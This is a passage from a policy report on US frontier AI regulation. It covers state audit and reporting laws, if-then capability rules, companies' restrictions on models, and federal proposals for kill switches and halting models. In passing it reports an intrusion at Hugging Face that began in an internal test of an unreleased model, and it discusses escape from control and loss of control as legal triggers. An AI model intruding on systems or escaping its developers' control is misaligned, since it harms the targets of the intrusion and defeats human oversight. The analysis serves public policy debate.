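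But the Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether that framework is good enough. If the framework promises a weak test and the company runs it, the auditor can truthfully report that the company complied. The audit would still catch a developer that published a demanding framework and then skipped the tests to meet a release date.

Developers also keep much of the control over audits. They choose and pay the auditor, who may hope to be rehired the next year. They can require the auditor to read documents on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report and send it to the state within 30 days of receiving it, but may first remove trade secrets and security details. Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version, so an auditor could report a dangerous security flaw without the state ever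 learning the details.

The first Illinois audits are unlikely to rule out deliberate deception, given the limits Brundage and colleagues found in current AI audits. They may still help the attorney general, because a company's failure to follow its framework is hard to see from outside, and a signed report describing the failure would be a good start to a lawsuit. New York's final law has no audit requirement or whistleblower protection, although earlier versions did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

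### Who reads the reports

Government staff have to understand what developers send them. California gave this job to its emergency office, which must review every incident report. New York gave it to a new office in the department that regulates banks and insurers, and Illinois uses its emergency management and homeland security agency. None of these bodies has a long record of judging AI tests, and the laws set no minimum number of specialists.

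New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of running the regulatory system, so their regulators depend less on each year's state budget. California's SB 53 has no such fee. Funding won't be enough if the few people who can evaluate frontier models prefer to work for the companies that build them. The NRC keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, but no state keeps them at AI laboratories. A regulator that only reads summaries may not notice that an important test is missing.

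### Burden and federal preemption

Critics of the RAISE Act said in 2025 that it could slow innovation and fracture national policy, TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported. Latham & Watkins says the detailed requirements for compliance and audit structures in Europe's Code may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. Private-sector experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey were also lukewarm about notification duties.

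Supporters think some burden is normal for a powerful technology. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, compared it to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. The comparison is a fair defence of regulation in general, but it doesn't show that these duties are worth the burden. Regulators also had many accidents to draw on when they wrote safety rules for cars and aircraft.

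These duties would probably cost the leading companies little. They already write system cards, and smaller frontier developers are exempt from most of the work. The audit is the main addition. If one cost $5 million, a made-up but generous figure, it would take 1% of revenue at the smallest company required to buy one. Staff time might matter more if auditors and several regulators asked for the same material in different forms.

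Lawyers disagree about how serious that problem is. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says New York's differences from California create another unique standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard. The laws' texts mostly support the second view. They share their main definitions and require nearly the same transparency reports, so one document can largely satisfy all three. They differ mainly in incident deadlines, registration and audits.

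Supporters of federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, object to a single state setting a de facto national standard. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois, so an audit required by Illinois legislators can affect the whole country. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not displace state laws by itself, and that any challenge to them would need further agency action or a court case.

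The state laws already offer a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. California's emergency office can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York has a similar provision but requires a copy of each report. Illinois accepts only a federal substitute that also requires comparable independent audits.

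A federal law with equivalent duties would preserve most of this evidence and could assign its review to people with more expertise. A law that cancelled the state duties without replacing them would end its collection just as California's first yearly summary was due and before any Illinois audit had taken place.

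## Restrictions triggered by a measurement

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report on their models, but these requirements don't stop a release. A false alarm does much more harm when it leads to an order to withhold a model. Companies and legislators have still tried to tie restrictions to measurements, usually by deciding in advance which results would justify a restriction.

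### If-then rules

An if-then rule is a commitment or law that fixes in advance what must happen if a measurement reaches a stated level. Transformer describes an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. The rule would apply to any model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. The developer could offer the model to users only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

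People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then rule. Suppose a restriction would cost $5 billion once it took effect, and a sceptic sees only a 5% chance that any model will reach the danger level in the next two years. She expects the rule to cost $250 million, plus the cost of testing, compared with $5 billion for an immediate restriction. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can support the rule because it would take effect in time.

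The sceptic also has to trust the test. If the test had a 20% chance of raising a false alarm when no model was dangerous, her expected cost would rise to about $1.2 billion. If-then rules do little to settle disagreements about what a result means. A biologist who thinks written virology tests are poor evidence about laboratory work will object to a trigger based on them, no matter when models reach it.

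During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer argued that governments should make companies write if-then commitments and keep them, because competition would otherwise tempt companies to ignore them. But it thought fixing particular commitments in law was premature, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or which safeguards would work. It also warned that, without any framework, a legislature that started work only after a model crossed a capability threshold might need another 24 months.

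The objection to writing particular commitments into law is now weaker for hacking than for biology. AISI can watch a model take over a realistic simulated network, whereas researchers still disagree about how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory. Hacking tests still go out of date quickly, so legislators could specify who decides and which restrictions follow, and let a regulator choose the tests.

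### What companies did with their results

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed extra safeguards, so it added them and still sold the model in May 2025. If the safeguards were unnecessary, the company would have lost little beyond the expense of adding them and the chance to answer some harmless questions that they blocked.

The phrase "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof to whoever says the model is safe. For example, imagined numbers can show the difference if danger begins at a 40% success rate on some task and tests put a model's true rate between 25% and 50%. A rule that required proof of danger would not apply, because the true rate might be below 40%, but a rule that applied unless the developer could rule out danger would take effect, because the rate might be above 40%.

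The second rule gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly. If more testing narrowed the range to 28–36%, the restriction would end. Under the first rule, a developer gains from leaving the range wide.

Some dangers are almost impossible to rule out. No test can show that a model couldn't help invent a weapon nobody has thought of, and if every new model scores high on a test for a dangerous capability, that test can't rule out the danger for any of them. A "cannot rule out" rule could therefore cover every frontier model indefinitely. That may be acceptable if the rule requires safeguards, but it would be hard to defend if the rule bans release.

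In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its most burdensome commitment, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Transformer had warned of roughly this, although Anthropic rewrote the pledge openly instead of ignoring it.

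The change is understandable, since one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on. A law could bind all American developers, but not foreign ones. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, argued in October that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would not stop, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

OpenAI restricted one ability instead of the whole model. After rating GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Customers lose much less this way than if OpenAI withheld the model, but the restriction works only if the refusals are hard to get around. A high hacking score can justify the restriction but doesn't show that it works, so OpenAI also has to test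 the safeguards.

### The Mythos episode

Anthropic placed a much broader restriction on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It announced the model in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave access to a limited group of organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in the world's most important software.

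Withholding the model gave these organisations a head start on attackers. The head start was probably only months long, given how quickly open-weight models have caught up on AISI's cyber tests.

Dean Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an urgent meeting of bank leaders to discuss how Mythos might affect financial stability. The White House, which had opposed Biden-era oversight of AI, began to consider requiring evaluation before release. The newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026) reports in *LLMs on Lockdown* that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's approval of drugs.

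The vetting that followed was voluntary. On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, announced evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Officials could learn about a dangerous ability before the public did, but the agreements did not give them the power to block a model. In October, federal policy still relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

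The US government used export controls to halt two of Anthropic's models that summer. Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The government evidently didn't need an AI safety law to act, but export controls are an awkward way to decide whether a model is safe to release at home, because they exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals.

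Some people doubted that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. They could point out that AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and that a company can benefit from a reputation for building powerful models. But the companies in Project Glasswing had access to the model and, according to Ball, seemed to think the danger was real.

Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought Mythos was "right about on trend" for its size and training compute. That makes its abilities less surprising but no less dangerous. If he is right, it supports using training compute as an early warning, because a regulator could have expected these abilities before anyone tested for them.

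### The case against licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission before releasing a model. Ball opposes this because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to judge. He also thinks the agency would face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over such a fundamental technology.

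His first reason works best against a licence that covers everything AI might do. An agency that judged only hacking and biological weapons would have an easier job, though it would still need tests good enough to clear safe models.

The concern about power is harder to answer. According to Jordamøn, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. If the government could also have withheld a licence, it would have had another way to pressure the company in a dispute that had little to do with whether its models were safe to sell.

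Ball would still have Congress set a national transparency standard, pay for government testing of national-security risks and create a network of private organisations to check developers' safety claims. These organisations would have no power to ban models, so they couldn't abuse that power or use it to stop a dangerous release.

### Three proposals for halting a model

Congress has considered two bills that, without a licensing system, would let an official halt a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. Anthropic has circulated a third proposal, which Politico published in October.

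| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | A serious incident outside structured testing | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Source of the danger | Help with certain weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or escape from control | An AI system that the company offers to others | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control |
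| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting other officials | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act on test results before a model had harmed anyone. The Secretary would have to put the factual basis in writing and, if the department had published methods for assessing the risk, apply them first. In an emergency, a preliminary judgement would be enough for an order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, unlike under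 a "cannot rule out" rule.

The bill accepts weaker evidence for a shorter order, but not for a milder one. Even if an order applied only to certain users, or only until the developer added particular safeguards, the Secretary would have to find the same imminent catastrophic risk as for a complete halt. Anthropic treated "cannot rule out" as enough to justify safeguards on Opus 4, which it still sold, but that finding probably wouldn't satisfy the FRONTIER Act.

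GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy cyber range would be useful but insufficient evidence under the bill. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, but the Secretary would have to judge the model as its developer released it. The Secretary would therefore also need evidence that users could get past the safeguards. The results would be more directly relevant to internal use if OpenAI's staff ran the model without the safeguards.

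Anthropic's draft has a similar damage threshold, but the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge. PYMNTS points out in *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not be enough. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading developers had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The department could still argue from tests and risk models, but it could not show the judge a past case of that size.

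Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the published account of Anthropic's draft states how probable the harm must be. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and another has a 90% chance of causing $900 million. The second has the higher expected damage ($810 million versus $500 million), but only the first could qualify, and only if a 1% chance counted as a foreseeable risk. Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act counts only single incidents, so a thousand separate ransomware attacks costing $5 million each wouldn't qualify.

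The AI Kill Switch Act relies more on incidents than on tests. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) instead describes a power to act when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, which might mean the government has to wait for a catastrophe before it can act.

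The bill might not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. That intrusion began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Unless regulators treated successive models as one system, the bill would not cover a new model at first, when people knew least about it.

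The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are broader than its power to halt models. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so the intrusion at Hugging Face would probably count as a reportable incident.

A separate Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill in September. He wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His example is a good reason to define the covered systems narrowly,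 but a weaker reason to wait for more evidence, because maintaining a working switch should be much less of a burden than using it.

### Who should decide

Critics of Anthropic's draft object to its rules for choosing evaluators as well as its damage threshold. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would instead license evaluators and require them to show their independence from the industry. Bullock still called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier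 developers had done, CNA reported.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the judge would only be required to weigh the harm that a halt would do to the developer, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). If he is right, the draft should also require the judge to consider the risk to the public of keeping the model in use.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on 18 October that it was probably time to revisit the 50-death threshold. He wanted to keep the judge as a check against abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected that a lower bar for classifying a system as frontier could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны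 специалистов* (2026).

A Commerce Secretary could act faster than a court and consult the government's own technical staff. But the Secretary serves the president, and might order an unjustified halt or refuse a justified one for political reasons. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A judge would be more independent, but would probably have to choose between rival experts' interpretations of the same tests.

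The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would also miss some models, no matter who held it, because it covers only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill lets officials raise that number but not lower it. If Epoch is right about GPT-5, a similar model could fall outside the power even if its test results were alarming. An order would normally cover later models trained largely on a halted model's outputs, which makes distillation less useful for evading the order. But it could not recover copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

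### Prospects after the elections

None of the three proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her outline of 19 November would leave stronger state laws in force, but she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

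Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive on 3 January. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Guthrie also supports requiring a kill switch, so the idea has some backing in both parties.

A broader bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, including four Republicans if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stricter rules, thinks those Republican votes will be hard to win at today's level of concern. He expects kill switches and incident reporting to have a better chance than a law that slows development.

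Wiblin thinks the intrusions at Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation did the most to build support in Congress. He guesses that a stronger law will need another event at least as shocking, and wants people to draft the law before then. If he is right, legislators are responding more to near misses than to test scores, even though the scores can be available earlier.
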